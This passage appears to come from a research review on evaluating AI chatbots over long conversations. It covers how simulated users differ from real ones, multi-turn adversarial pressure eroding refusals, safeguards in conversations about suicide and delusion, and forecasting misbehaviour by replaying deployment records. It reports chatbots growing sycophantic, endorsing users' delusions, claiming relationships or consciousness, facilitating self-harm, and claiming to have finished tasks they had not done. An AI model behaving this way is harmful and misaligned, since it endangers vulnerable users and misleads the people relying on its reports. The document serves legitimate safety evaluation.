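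None of these studies applies its method to a long agent run. Wu and Hilton, Parulekar and Liu, and Angell and colleagues all leave longer interactions to future work. The survey of related work by Liu and colleagues covers methods for single replies, rare tokens and populations of prompts, but includes no estimate of an agent's failure rate over hundreds of turns. A laboratory may have made one without publishing it. Any such estimate would depend on the simulated users and tools as much as on the agent, because what the user says and what the tools return affect the chance of passing each level.

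## Comparisons of simulated users with people

In a test of a long chat, the simulated user writes half of the conversation, so it determines the term P(user message | history so far) in the earlier formula for the probability of reaching a history. If its messages differ from those a person would write, the test reaches different late states, even with the same assistant.

### How a simulated user works

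Most simulated users are ordinary assistant models with a prompt that gives them a goal, a persona, instructions and a stopping rule. In one τ-bench task, the goal is to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home, or only the thermostat if the shop has no suitable keyboard. The persona might be a customer who is impatient or new to computers. The instructions usually tell the model to stay in the customer's role and invent nothing beyond the task. *ISE* (2026) also has simulated senior employees write briefly and technically, while junior ones explain the goal in detail. The conversation ends when the model writes a special marker to signal that the goal is met, or after a set number of turns.

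Software passes messages between the two models. The simulator reads its prompt and the whole conversation before each message, so it can respond to what the assistant just wrote. These conversations can run far longer than would be practical with people. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, generated 15,000 conversations in which the simulated user wrote 50 follow-up messages each. At 30 seconds a message, people would need 6,250 hours to type them.

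Some benchmarks audit their simulators. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) checks whether the simulated user contradicts its task or persona, gives away the answer, ignores the assistant or stops at the wrong moment. This catches a simulator that breaks its instructions, but one that follows them all can still behave unlike a real customer.

### Miscalibration by difficulty and dialect

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) replaced the simulated customer in τ-bench with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each participant attempted four of 18 retail tasks by chatting with a GPT-4o agent. The agent succeeded if it left the shop's database in the correct state and gave the customer the required information.

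To get tasks of varying difficulty, the researchers first ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as the customer. They chose three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five, so the average success rate with simulated customers was 50%. With American participants it was 45.2%. The rates differed more at individual difficulty levels. On the three tasks where the agent always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On the three where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

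Some of the gap on the hardest tasks would appear even with a perfect simulator. A task that the agent completes 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row, so some tasks landed in the hardest group by bad luck. Luck is a weaker explanation for the 60% group, because the average over all 115 retail tasks was 68%, and a rerun with simulated customers would probably not lower that group's success rate to 39%.

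Seshadri and colleagues summarize the mismatch as a calibration error, which is the average size of the gap across the six difficulty levels, weighted by the number of attempts at each. The table shows this error in percentage points.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
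| US, Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference between the two American dialects remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. They recruited only Black speakers of African American Vernacular English and only White speakers of the other dialect, so the study can't separate dialect from other differences between the groups. The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over, though only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English in that age group took part. The differences between countries were not significant.

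The choice of simulator also affects the score. The same agent's success rate on all 115 retail tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A tester who upgrades the simulator between tests of two versions of an agent could mistake such a difference for an improvement in the agent.

Conversations with people and with simulators also failed for different reasons. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with human customers, and the customer alone for 40.0% and 62.2%, respectively. Failures with simulated customers are therefore better evidence of how well the agent executes its task than of how it copes with misunderstandings and partly followed instructions.

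### Cooperative customers

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on all 165 retail and airline tasks. Three separate groups of people covered the full set, and GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout. The table compares people's messages with those of GPT-4o, one of the simulators.

| Share of customer messages that | People | GPT-4o |
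|---|---|---|
| were short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contained polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| expressed uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switched to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators also gave information earlier than people did. In the paper's illustration, a simulated customer opens with a full name, email address, order number and date, while a person asks for help with a return "under Sarah". When something goes wrong, a person may call it ridiculous and demand that the agent waive a fee, while a simulator politely offers another way to look up the account. Zhou and colleagues used word lists and text patterns to count these behaviors across whole conversations, so the percentages don't show how either group reacted to a particular mistake.

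The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people. It completed more with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%, which the researchers call an "easy mode". They combined behavior, task outcomes and ratings of the agent into an index from 0 to 100. The groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably better simulators.

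A simulator can match people's outcomes fairly closely even when its behavior differs from theirs. The calibration error between groups of people was 8.1 points, which is a rough floor for any simulator. GPT-4o was unusually polite, but its error was only 9.6 points, while GPT-5.1 had a higher overall index and an error of 17.2. Testers who need only a success rate might therefore prefer a different simulator from testers who need realistic conversations.

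Participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's automatic check scored as failures. Some were probably wrong, since they couldn't see the database, but the check also rejects valid alternative solutions. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations, it scored the agent's human-likeness about half the rating scale higher than people did, so a simulated user is a poor source of satisfaction ratings.

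Both studies also paid people to act out a written goal. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that a simulated customer with an assigned goal can't decide that it no longer wants the product. The paid participants had the same constraint, so comparisons with them probably understate the difference between simulated and real customers.

### Similar totals, different paths

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, tested whether a simulator can reproduce a particular person. Forty people each completed two shopping tasks with Amazon's assistant Rufus. The researchers then gave a model each person's background and had it repeat the tasks. The simulated shoppers took about as many turns as the people and mostly made the same decision about whether to buy, but their sequences of actions had little in common with the people's. The person and the simulated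 shopper chose the same product in only about 2% of pairs.

That may be good enough for a tester who wants to count purchases. It is less suitable for building a long-run state, because the path determines what the assistant reads and what its memory store keeps, and an assistant that remembers the wrong product will give different advice next month.

Simulators may be more useful for measuring the effect of a change. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites a study by Kirk and colleagues, which found that participants and their simulated twins changed their responses by similar amounts as conditions changed. If this holds for a particular test, a simulator with the wrong overall failure rate could still show which of two safeguards works better. Testers can't assume that it holds, because the paper also cites evidence that simulated customers differ less between groups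 than real customers do.

### Losing the persona and the goal

None of these studies observed people in long conversations. The τ-bench chats in the study by Seshadri and colleagues averaged about 15 turns. The direct evidence on longer conversations is about whether a simulator keeps following its instructions, which researchers can measure without comparing it with a person.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, had small open models play a patient, a student or a conversation partner, and used a grader to check each simulated person's messages against the assigned background. They note that simulated patients with depression tend to be instantly "cured" after a few turns of therapy. Larger models did not solve this. Qwen3-32B was consistent with its background in 97% of messages as a student and 99% as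 a conversation partner, but only 46% as a patient.

Abdulhai and colleagues also measured conversations of 10 to 300 messages. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B gradually became less consistent with their backgrounds but more consistent with their own earlier messages. The researchers suggest that once a persona has drifted, its messages agree with one another. A tester who only looks for contradictions within a conversation could therefore miss the drift.

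The grader made some questionable calls. One patient, whose background described severe imposter syndrome, worried that one wrong move would bring everything crashing down. The grader marked this as inconsistent, although such a patient would naturally fear this. The consistency scores may therefore be too low in places, particularly for patients.

A simulator can also take over the other side's role. *Echoing* (2025) studied conversations between two agents with different roles and found that when this happened, it happened at turn 7.6 on average, and that it became more likely as the conversation went on. *SPASM* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Developers train the underlying models to be helpful assistants, so the simulated user tends to slip back into giving support and advice. Each slip stays in the context and makes the next one more likely.

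Simulated users can drift from their goals as well as their personas. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) gave a simulated user 500 multi-step workflows. With ordinary prompting, Qwen3 235B, playing the user, failed to pursue the goal correctly in 137 of them. Half of the errors that a grader found were goal drift, such as skipping a step, doing tasks out of order or switching to a fallback too early. The assistant chose the right tool almost every time, so the simulator caused the failures. In a test meant to measure only the assistant, these failures could have counted against it.

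### An adversarial user at depth 101

Salmani and Lewis tested whether assistants keep refusing when a user keeps asking. They used one request for specialized medical advice and one for information about building weapons. The same model played both the assistant and the user under different instructions, and the safety classifier Llama Guard 4 labeled every message. Depth counts the turns of both speakers after the opening request, so a conversation of depth 101 contains 51 assistant replies.

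In the short version, the researchers generated two alternatives at every turn and followed every branch to depth 11. In the long version, they sampled 2,500 separate conversations for each model and request. The table shows the share of assistant replies that the classifier rated as safe.

| Model and request | First reply | Depth 11 | Depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
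| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Between two thirds and three quarters of each decline had happened by depth 11, after six assistant replies. A short multi-turn test would have found most of the decline but overestimated how safe the models were at depth 101.

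The simulated user's messages, by contrast, became safer. Many were unsafe at first, but after depth 30 to 40 about half or more were safe for much of the remaining conversation. The assistant's replies did not recover. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier requests and concessions remain in the context and keep influencing the model, but caution that a harmless-looking message can still pursue the harmful goal indirectly.

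The messages may also have become milder because of simulator drift, in which the user model slips back toward its normal behavior. If so, the last part of the conversation no longer tests persistent pressure. The experiment can't distinguish drift from a shift to subtler tactics, but graders could judge whether the late messages still pursue the adversary's goal. To test the influence of the history, a tester could send the same late message to the assistant in a fresh context, as in the earlier reset experiments.

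The rates come from only two opening requests and one classifier, which may label ambiguous replies differently than people would. The simulated user also continues after receiving an unsafe answer, when a real person might stop. The results therefore show how these assistants behave at depth 101 under this procedure, not how often real conversations reach that depth.

### Who is still talking after 1,000 messages

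Real users can leave, so the people in long chats are not a random sample of those who started. Suppose that 90% of users have a 1% chance of leaving after each message they send, and the other 10% have a 0.1% chance. After 500 user messages, or 1,000 counting the replies, about 0.7% of the first group and 61% of the second remain. The second group then makes up about 91% of the remaining users.

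A simulated user that matches the average person at the start would not match the average person still in the conversation at message 1,000. The reasons people stay may also affect safety, since someone who enjoys being agreed with might stay longer with an agreeable assistant. This is an inference from how selection works, and none of the studies above measured it. It suggests that testers should model who stays as well as what they write.

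### Tested repairs

Measured improvements are clearest for drift. Abdulhai and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding desired outputs, and used the grader's consistency score as the reward. Consistency rose from 66% to 90% for simulated patients, from 82% to 99% for simulated students and from 62% to 98% for simulated conversation partners. However, this training may also penalize legitimate change, such as the improvement a real patient might show over a year of conversations.

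Prompting helps without retraining. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models play students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Four models rated the student's symptoms every four turns on an established questionnaire. The researchers compared three ways of correcting the student:

- Repeating the full persona reduced the modeled rate of drift by 35–38%.
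- A two-sentence reminder to remember the persona reduced it by 22–27%.
- A new instruction from a monitoring model, based on which symptoms had become too strong or too weak, reduced it by 87%.

Correcting drift only after it appeared worked no better than correcting on a fixed schedule, and no method eliminated it. The 87% figure is partly a product of the study's design, because the monitor saw the same questionnaire items that the researchers used to measure success. The target was the simulated student's own behavior in the first four turns, so the result shows stability but provides little evidence of resemblance to real students.

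For goal drift, *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* reports that its method, ReUST, cut the number of failed workflows from 137 to 34 out of 500.

One way to make simulators resemble people is to train them on dialogues written by real users. *TRACER* (2026) asked annotators to pick the human from pairs of dialogues, one by a real user and one by a simulator. They picked correctly more than 98% of the time when the simulator was a general-purpose model, 61.8% after supervised training on examples, and 49.5% after the full training method, about the same as guessing. But specialized simulators haven't done as well on customer-service tasks. Four that Zhou and colleagues tested scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on their index, below the best general-purpose models. The agent also succeeded less often with these four than with people, which the researchers attribute to the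 simulators' difficulty in following complex instructions.

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) argues for starting from base models, because assistant models stay too agreeable when they play a user. To simulate users in distress, *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains on models of how a patient's thoughts, feelings and behavior influence one another.

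Researchers have also tried prompting simulators to act as less cooperative customers. Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona prompt based on their own findings and tried it with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. Some behaviors moved closer to people's, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. Seshadri and colleagues told GPT-4o to limit its politeness. The calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and 6.2 for Indian participants, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulator an Indian name and city reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, while giving it a Kenyan name and city increased the error for Kenyan participants by 8.6.

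The politeness instruction moved 11 of the 18 tasks to a different difficulty level, but these changes could partly be noise. With five runs per task, a task with a true success rate of 50% would change level by chance in about three out of four reruns.

Testers can also calibrate simulators against a sample of people. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) represents users as calibrated embeddings, which are lists of numbers that condition the simulator. In all six settings tested, a judge found these simulators harder to tell from people than one without a persona. The error in simulated success rates changes sign with task difficulty and varies between groups, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct it. Zhou and colleagues recommend running the broad comparison with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the agents' ranking holds. They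 also advise using separate sets of human conversations to improve the simulator and to evaluate it.

Running 1,000-message conversations with even a small sample of people is expensive. A cheaper check is to start from recorded conversations, as *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* does when it compares simulated and real users after the assistant disagrees with them. A tester could cut a long record at message 900, have the simulator write the next user message many times, and compare these messages with what people wrote at similar points. This directly tests P(user message | history so far) late in a conversation. It doesn't test whether the simulator would have reached that point, because small differences at each turn could add up to a different conversation.

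## Evidence on safeguards in long emotional conversations

Someone who confides in a chatbot for months may mention suicide or express a delusional belief only after hundreds of messages. Developers train chatbots to handle these moments, for example by giving the number of a crisis line or declining to confirm a delusion. It is hard to establish whether such safeguards weaken as a conversation gets longer, because other things usually change too. The user often becomes more distressed, and the chatbot's earlier replies can shape its later ones. The evidence comes from lawsuits and company statements, tests with simulated users, and transcripts from people who say that a chatbot harmed them.

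### A lawsuit and an admission

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with him, six times as often as he did, according to the news report *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*. Even if the count is right, it can't show whether the safeguards weakened, because it doesn't separate crisis-line referrals from harmful replies or track changes over time.

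That month, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT may at first refer a person to a suicide hotline, but much later in the conversation give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

OpenAI's admission is credible evidence that such failures happen, because the company can read its own records and had little to gain from saying so. But it published no failure rates. A chatbot with the same small chance of a bad answer at every message would also fail eventually in a long enough chat, even if its safeguards never weakened.

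OpenAI has since changed ChatGPT several times. Its *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* set out a plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, also from OpenAI, describes moving such conversations to safer models and reminding people to take breaks.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced safety summaries. A model writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT reads them when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, even in a later conversation. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to use these notes and keeps them for a limited time. In its internal tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others.

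OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates or say whether the 50% increase is relative. In either case, the new rate can't exceed 100%, so the earlier version gave the intended response in at most two thirds of the self-harm tests. OpenAI made the tests hard on purpose, using conversations designed to resemble dangerous ones, so the results don't show how often ChatGPT failed in actual use. The notes also add to the hidden context that an outsider testing through the API probably can't reproduce.

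### Simulated users in distress

Testing a chatbot's worst behavior on people in crisis would be unethical, so most experiments use a model to play them. *AI Induced Psychosis* (Hua, 2025) describes the benchmark Spiral-Bench, in which Kimi K2 plays a curious, overeager "seeker" who eventually rants about delusional beliefs. Kirgis and colleagues adapted this benchmark to compare ChatGPT's website with the API. GPT-4o initially did better on the website, but this advantage had disappeared by about turn 15.

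Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, simulated a wider range of people. They combined five vulnerabilities, such as depression, mania and psychosis, with six things a person might want from a chatbot, such as confirmation of a belief or permission for a risky plan. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each of the 30 resulting users three times with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. A grader scored every reply for concerning behavior on a scale from 1 to 10.

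The scores rose as conversations went on, fastest for users with mania or psychosis. Newer chatbots generally scored lower than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Twenty-seven clinicians also rated a sample of the replies. Their ratings correlated slightly better with the grader's (r = 0.49) than with one another's (r = 0.41), so the grader was about as reliable as a single clinician, and neither was very precise.

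Each conversation ended after ten exchanges, or earlier if the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed. This rule lowers the average score at later turns by removing the worst conversations early. But it also makes scores rise within those conversations, because each one ends on a bad reply. The simulated user also had instructions to provoke a failure, so its messages may have become more provocative with each turn.

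A second experiment gives better evidence that earlier replies affect later ones. The researchers found the first reply in a conversation to score at least 7 and continued the conversation from there twice, once with the original reply and once with a safer rewrite. The chatbot's next reply was less concerning after the rewrite. The difference was small, about 0.4 points, but it lasted for at least five more exchanges. The simulated user could also react to the rewrite, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from the chatbot reading its own words.

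Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, separated the effects of delusion from those of distress. They based 30 personas on 40 real cases and gave each persona a theme, such as a belief that the AI is sentient. Qwen3.6-27B played every persona in two versions of a 16-turn conversation, one with the delusion and one without. In both versions, the persona went from no distress through mild and moderate distress to thoughts of harming themselves or others in the last four turns.

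In the conversations with distress alone, the six chatbots suggested professional or other support more often as the distress grew. When the delusion was added, GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B suggested help more often, and the three smaller open models suggested it less often. OLMo 3 7B suggested help at least once in the last four turns of 66% of conversations without the delusion and 22% of those with it. The smaller models did this even though, when the researchers asked the chatbots to assess the user's distress before replying, they recognized it about equally well with and without the delusion.

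The user's distress rose with the number of turns, so this result isn't evidence that length weakens safeguards. Varying how long the user stayed at each level of distress made no detectable difference on average. But the user always disclosed thoughts of harm in the last four turns, so the study can't compare the same disclosure made early and late.

Aquilina and colleagues suspect that the chatbot's earlier agreement matters more. In the delusional conversations, the longer a chatbot had gone along with the user's premises, the less often it suggested help (r = −0.44). In conversations without a delusion, the correlation was weakly positive (r = 0.26). They call this accumulated agreement "narrative debt" and present its effect as a hypothesis.

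They also tested whether prompts could help the four open models. Asking a model to assess the user's distress first led it to suggest help more often, but it confirmed delusions as much as before. Confirmation fell significantly only when the model first judged whether the beliefs were delusional and then wrote a recommendation for its own reply. This depends on the model detecting the delusion, and OLMo 3 7B missed 80% of the delusional turns. *AI Psychosis* (2026) also reports that delusion-related language grew much less when each reply took into account a score for the user's current delusional language.

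### Thirty scripted messages in thirty days

A simulated user reacts to each reply, so two chatbots soon face different conversations. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* by sending the same 30 scripted messages, one a day, to 15 models. The imaginary user was stressed, isolated and short of sleep, and became more and more suspicious of technology, including the chatbot. Four psychology students rated every reply.

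The three Claude 4.5 models began treating the messages as a possible clinical problem within three to six days, and GPT-4o did so on day 22. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, never did. Recognizing the problem didn't guarantee that a model would protect the user. GPT-5.1 Instant first treated the messages this way on day 7 and did so consistently from day 21, but it never suggested that the user step away from the chatbot.

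Claude Opus 3 and DeepSeek-V3 behaved somewhat like OpenAI's hotline example. Each mentioned professional help once, on day 3, and never again, even though the user got worse. However, each model had only one conversation, so a second run might have gone differently. The user also followed a script and got worse no matter what the chatbot said, so the test can't show how a chatbot's replies would affect a user.

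### One history at three lengths

A tester can measure the effect of the history by keeping the final message fixed and changing only what comes before it. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, did this with a 116-turn conversation of about 30,000 tokens between GPT-5 and a researcher playing "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. Five models received the same test messages with no history, after the first 50 turns, or after all 116. People then rated the replies for risk and safety.

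GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro were risky overall and tended to get worse with more conversation history. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant were much safer and intervened more strongly as the history grew. These two models often drew on the relationship in the transcript and took responsibility for earlier mistakes, so that a change of direction wouldn't feel like a betrayal. A test without history would have made the first three models look safer than they were and missed the improvement in the other two.

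The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the history became more extreme as it grew. By turn 116 the chatbot had taken the name Anima, claimed to be conscious and begun keeping a log with Lee of evidence for the simulation. A padded history of the same length would show how much of the change came from length alone.

The models also had to continue from replies that GPT-5 had written. Claude Opus 4.5 might never have let the conversation get that far, so its behavior at turn 116 shows how it would take over such a chat, not how it would handle one from the start. It may also have been more cautious because it suspected that the replies weren't its own, just as a warning about inserted text increased caution in the prefill experiments.

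### What real transcripts show

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, analyzed 390,447 messages in chatbot conversations with 19 people, many from a support group, who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A language model labeled 28.6% of the chatbots' messages and 15.3% of the people's as endorsing a delusion.

The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which every delusional message makes later ones more likely, with an influence that fades over time. People had a strong but brief influence on the chatbots. The chatbots' influence on their own later messages lasted much longer, halving after about 2.5 of their replies. On average, it raised the log-odds of another delusional message by 1.09, roughly tripling the odds. Because each message's influence fades within a few replies, a long spiral continues only if new delusional messages keep appearing.

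These are correlations in time. A person's worsening state could produce a run of delusional exchanges on its own, and the model's estimate of the chatbot's influence might include part of that run. But the result fits the experiment by Weilnhammer and colleagues, in which changing a single reply made later ones safer.

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, used what appears to be largely the same collection, so the two studies are not independent. They selected 589 conversation histories from 18 people, each up to 20 messages long, and tested newer models on them:

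1. The model under test reads the history up to one of the person's messages and writes a reply.
2. GPT-5.1 grades the reply for one of 16 behaviors, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm.
3. The software discards the reply, puts the original chatbot's reply back, and moves on to the person's next message.

A history with ten user messages therefore produces ten separate tests, each of one reply, and every model faces the same messages from a real person. The drawback, as with any replay, is that a model's replies never affect what the person says next. Even if a model would have calmed the person down at the fifth message, it still has to answer the angrier messages that the person went on to write.

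The main tests used short histories because the researchers had to check every message for personal details by hand. In separate tests with GPT-5.4, they added earlier messages from the same conversations. The rate at which the model failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with 350 more messages. This is the closest the evidence comes to measuring the weakening that OpenAI described, but it has several limitations:

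- The self-harm histories come from six people, so a few unusual conversations could have a large effect.
- The 41.1% covers only histories with at least 350 earlier messages to add, while the 30.0% matches GPT-5.4's score on the full set. Histories from deep inside long conversations may be harder at any length.
- The score counts every reply in a history, including replies to messages in which the person may not have mentioned self-harm.

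In a regression that controlled for how often the chatbot had already shown each behavior, 100 more messages still lowered the rate at which it discouraged harm by about four percentage points. Over 350 messages that would be about 14 points, similar in size to the rise in the self-harm result. More context also increased delusional replies and expressions of closeness, but had no clear effect on flattery or on replies that facilitated harm.

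### Why the original model looks milder on a rerun

Moore and colleagues also reran GPT-4o, the model behind most of the original replies. The table shows the share of replies with each kind of behavior.

| Behavior | Original transcripts | GPT-4o, rerun | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional | 86% | 50% | 16% |
| Sycophantic | 62% | 36% | 21% |
| Claiming a relationship | 67% | 36% | 11% |
| Facilitating harm | 12% | 7% | under 1% |
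| Discouraging harm | 25% | 22% | 63% |

The rerun looks much milder partly because the researchers chose stretches of conversation in which the chatbot had shown the behavior unusually often. Suppose GPT-4o endorses a delusion half the time in 1,000 similar moments, and a researcher keeps only the 500 in which it did. The original rate in this set is therefore 100%. If the same model answers those 500 messages again, it will endorse the delusion about half the time, even though the model hasn't changed.

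Moore and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's hidden instructions, its memory or a different version of GPT-4o may also have made the original replies worse. Only 64% of the original messages are known to come from GPT-4o, and the model behind another 26% is unknown. Rerunning GPT-4o on randomly chosen histories would remove the effect of selection, so any remaining gap would come from these other causes.

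Comparing new models with the original transcripts therefore exaggerates their progress. The rerun of GPT-4o is a fairer baseline. Its rate of delusional replies was 50%, compared with 16% for GPT-5.4, which is still a large improvement. However, Moore and colleagues found no steady improvement with newer or larger models. For example, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave more delusional replies than the older GPT-4 Turbo.

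### Where the results agree and conflict

Tests with simulated and real conversations both show that earlier messages affect how models respond, and that testing a single message can miss serious failures. Broadly the same models also appear riskier in both. Grok models did badly in the audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues, in the 116-turn history and on the real transcripts, while recent GPT-5 models did much better. Results for the Claude models are less consistent. They were among the safest in the simulations, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 discouraged self-harm in only 28% of its replies to real histories, compared with 70% for GPT-5.4.

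The findings conflict most sharply on how a longer history affects the better models. Nicholls and colleagues found that the two safest models intervened more with more history, while Moore and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, one of the best models they tested, discouraged self-harm less often. The studies differ in models, lengths and behaviors, so both results may be right.

One possible explanation is that the added text affected the models differently. Nicholls and colleagues started with a single message, and each addition gave the models more evidence that Lee was unwell. The histories from real people already contained signs of danger, so 350 earlier messages may have distracted the models more than they added evidence. No experiment has tested this directly. A tester could present the same dangerous exchange after the person's real earlier messages, after neutral text of the same length,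 and with no earlier text.

OpenAI's statement fits the second pattern better, since it describes a chatbot that responds well at first and badly later. The simulations have 10 to 30 user messages, which is too few to show whether a chatbot that starts out responding well still does so after months.

### Harm to people

All of these tests measure what a chatbot writes, not its effect on the reader. Aquilina and colleagues note that only a clinically supervised study that follows people over time could show whether a pattern of replies makes psychosis worse. Mehta and colleagues point out that exposing vulnerable people to different chatbot behavior in an experiment would be unethical.

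The donated transcripts can't show how much chatbots add to the risk either, because the people in them were selected for having been harmed or having experienced delusions. Some of them might have developed delusions anyway, and there is no comparison group of similar people who had similar conversations and came to no harm. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses the term "AI-associated psychosis" because researchers have yet to establish that chatbots cause it. Nicholls and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of possible psychosis or mania, but this figure includes people whose symptoms have nothing to do with ChatGPT.

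A reply that scores as safe does not necessarily help the user. Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting a delusion is often ineffective. Sterna and colleagues count Claude Haiku 4.5's early advice to stop using the chatbot as a possible failure, which they call premature medicalization. A real person who received that advice on day 3 might see a doctor or turn to another chatbot that agrees with them, but a scripted user sends the next message regardless of the advice.

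## Forecasts from replayed deployment records

The studies of real delusional chats couldn't measure how often such failures happen in use, because the researchers chose histories in which something had already gone wrong. A developer can avoid this problem by drawing conversations at random from its own records. OpenAI did so in Deployment Simulation, a method it published in June 2026 for forecasting how often a new model will misbehave after release.

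### From a recorded chat to a forecast

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes the method in five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model.
2. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and delete the rest.
3. The candidate model reads this prefix and writes the next reply.
4. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet. A grader then labels every reply for each kind on the list, and the share of labeled replies is the forecast.
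5. After release, the same graders label the candidate's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Suppose someone exchanged 40 messages with GPT-5.2 about a tax return, and the sample includes the user's 15th message. GPT-5.4 reads the 14 earlier exchanges between the user and GPT-5.2, then answers the 15th message. The software grades that answer and doesn't continue the conversation.

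In the notation used earlier, replay estimates

Σ P_old(c) × P_new(fail | c),

where P_old(c) is the share of the old model's replies that start from context c. Random sampling supplies these shares, which a tester who writes histories by hand has to guess.

Sampling messages instead of whole conversations matters for long-run testing because a sample of messages reaches late states about as often as the product does. If 999 chats have three user messages each and one chat has 500, the long chat supplies 14% of the user messages but only 0.1% of the conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) instead describes sampling uniformly among conversations and regenerating the final reply, which would give the long chat the same weight as each short one. The published results pool conversations of every length, so they don't show whether forecasts are as accurate at message 1,000 as at message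 3.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and about 700,000 came from GPT-5.4. All four were the versions that reason before answering. The graders looked for 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violence, and most of the others were kinds of deception, such as claiming to have finished a task without doing it.

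### Direction and size of the changes

OpenAI already had a set of prompts, called Challenging Prompts, taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Two models' failure rates on these prompts can be used to predict which will misbehave more in use. The researchers compared this method with replay on categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

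All 13 cases concern disallowed content, because Challenging Prompts, the older prompt set, doesn't cover the other categories. With the other categories included, replay was right about 84% of the large changes. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were for extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero on the prompts, so the comparison predicted no change. The threshold for a large change depends on information that nobody has before release. Across all 27 comparisons of disallowed content, large and small, replay was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times.

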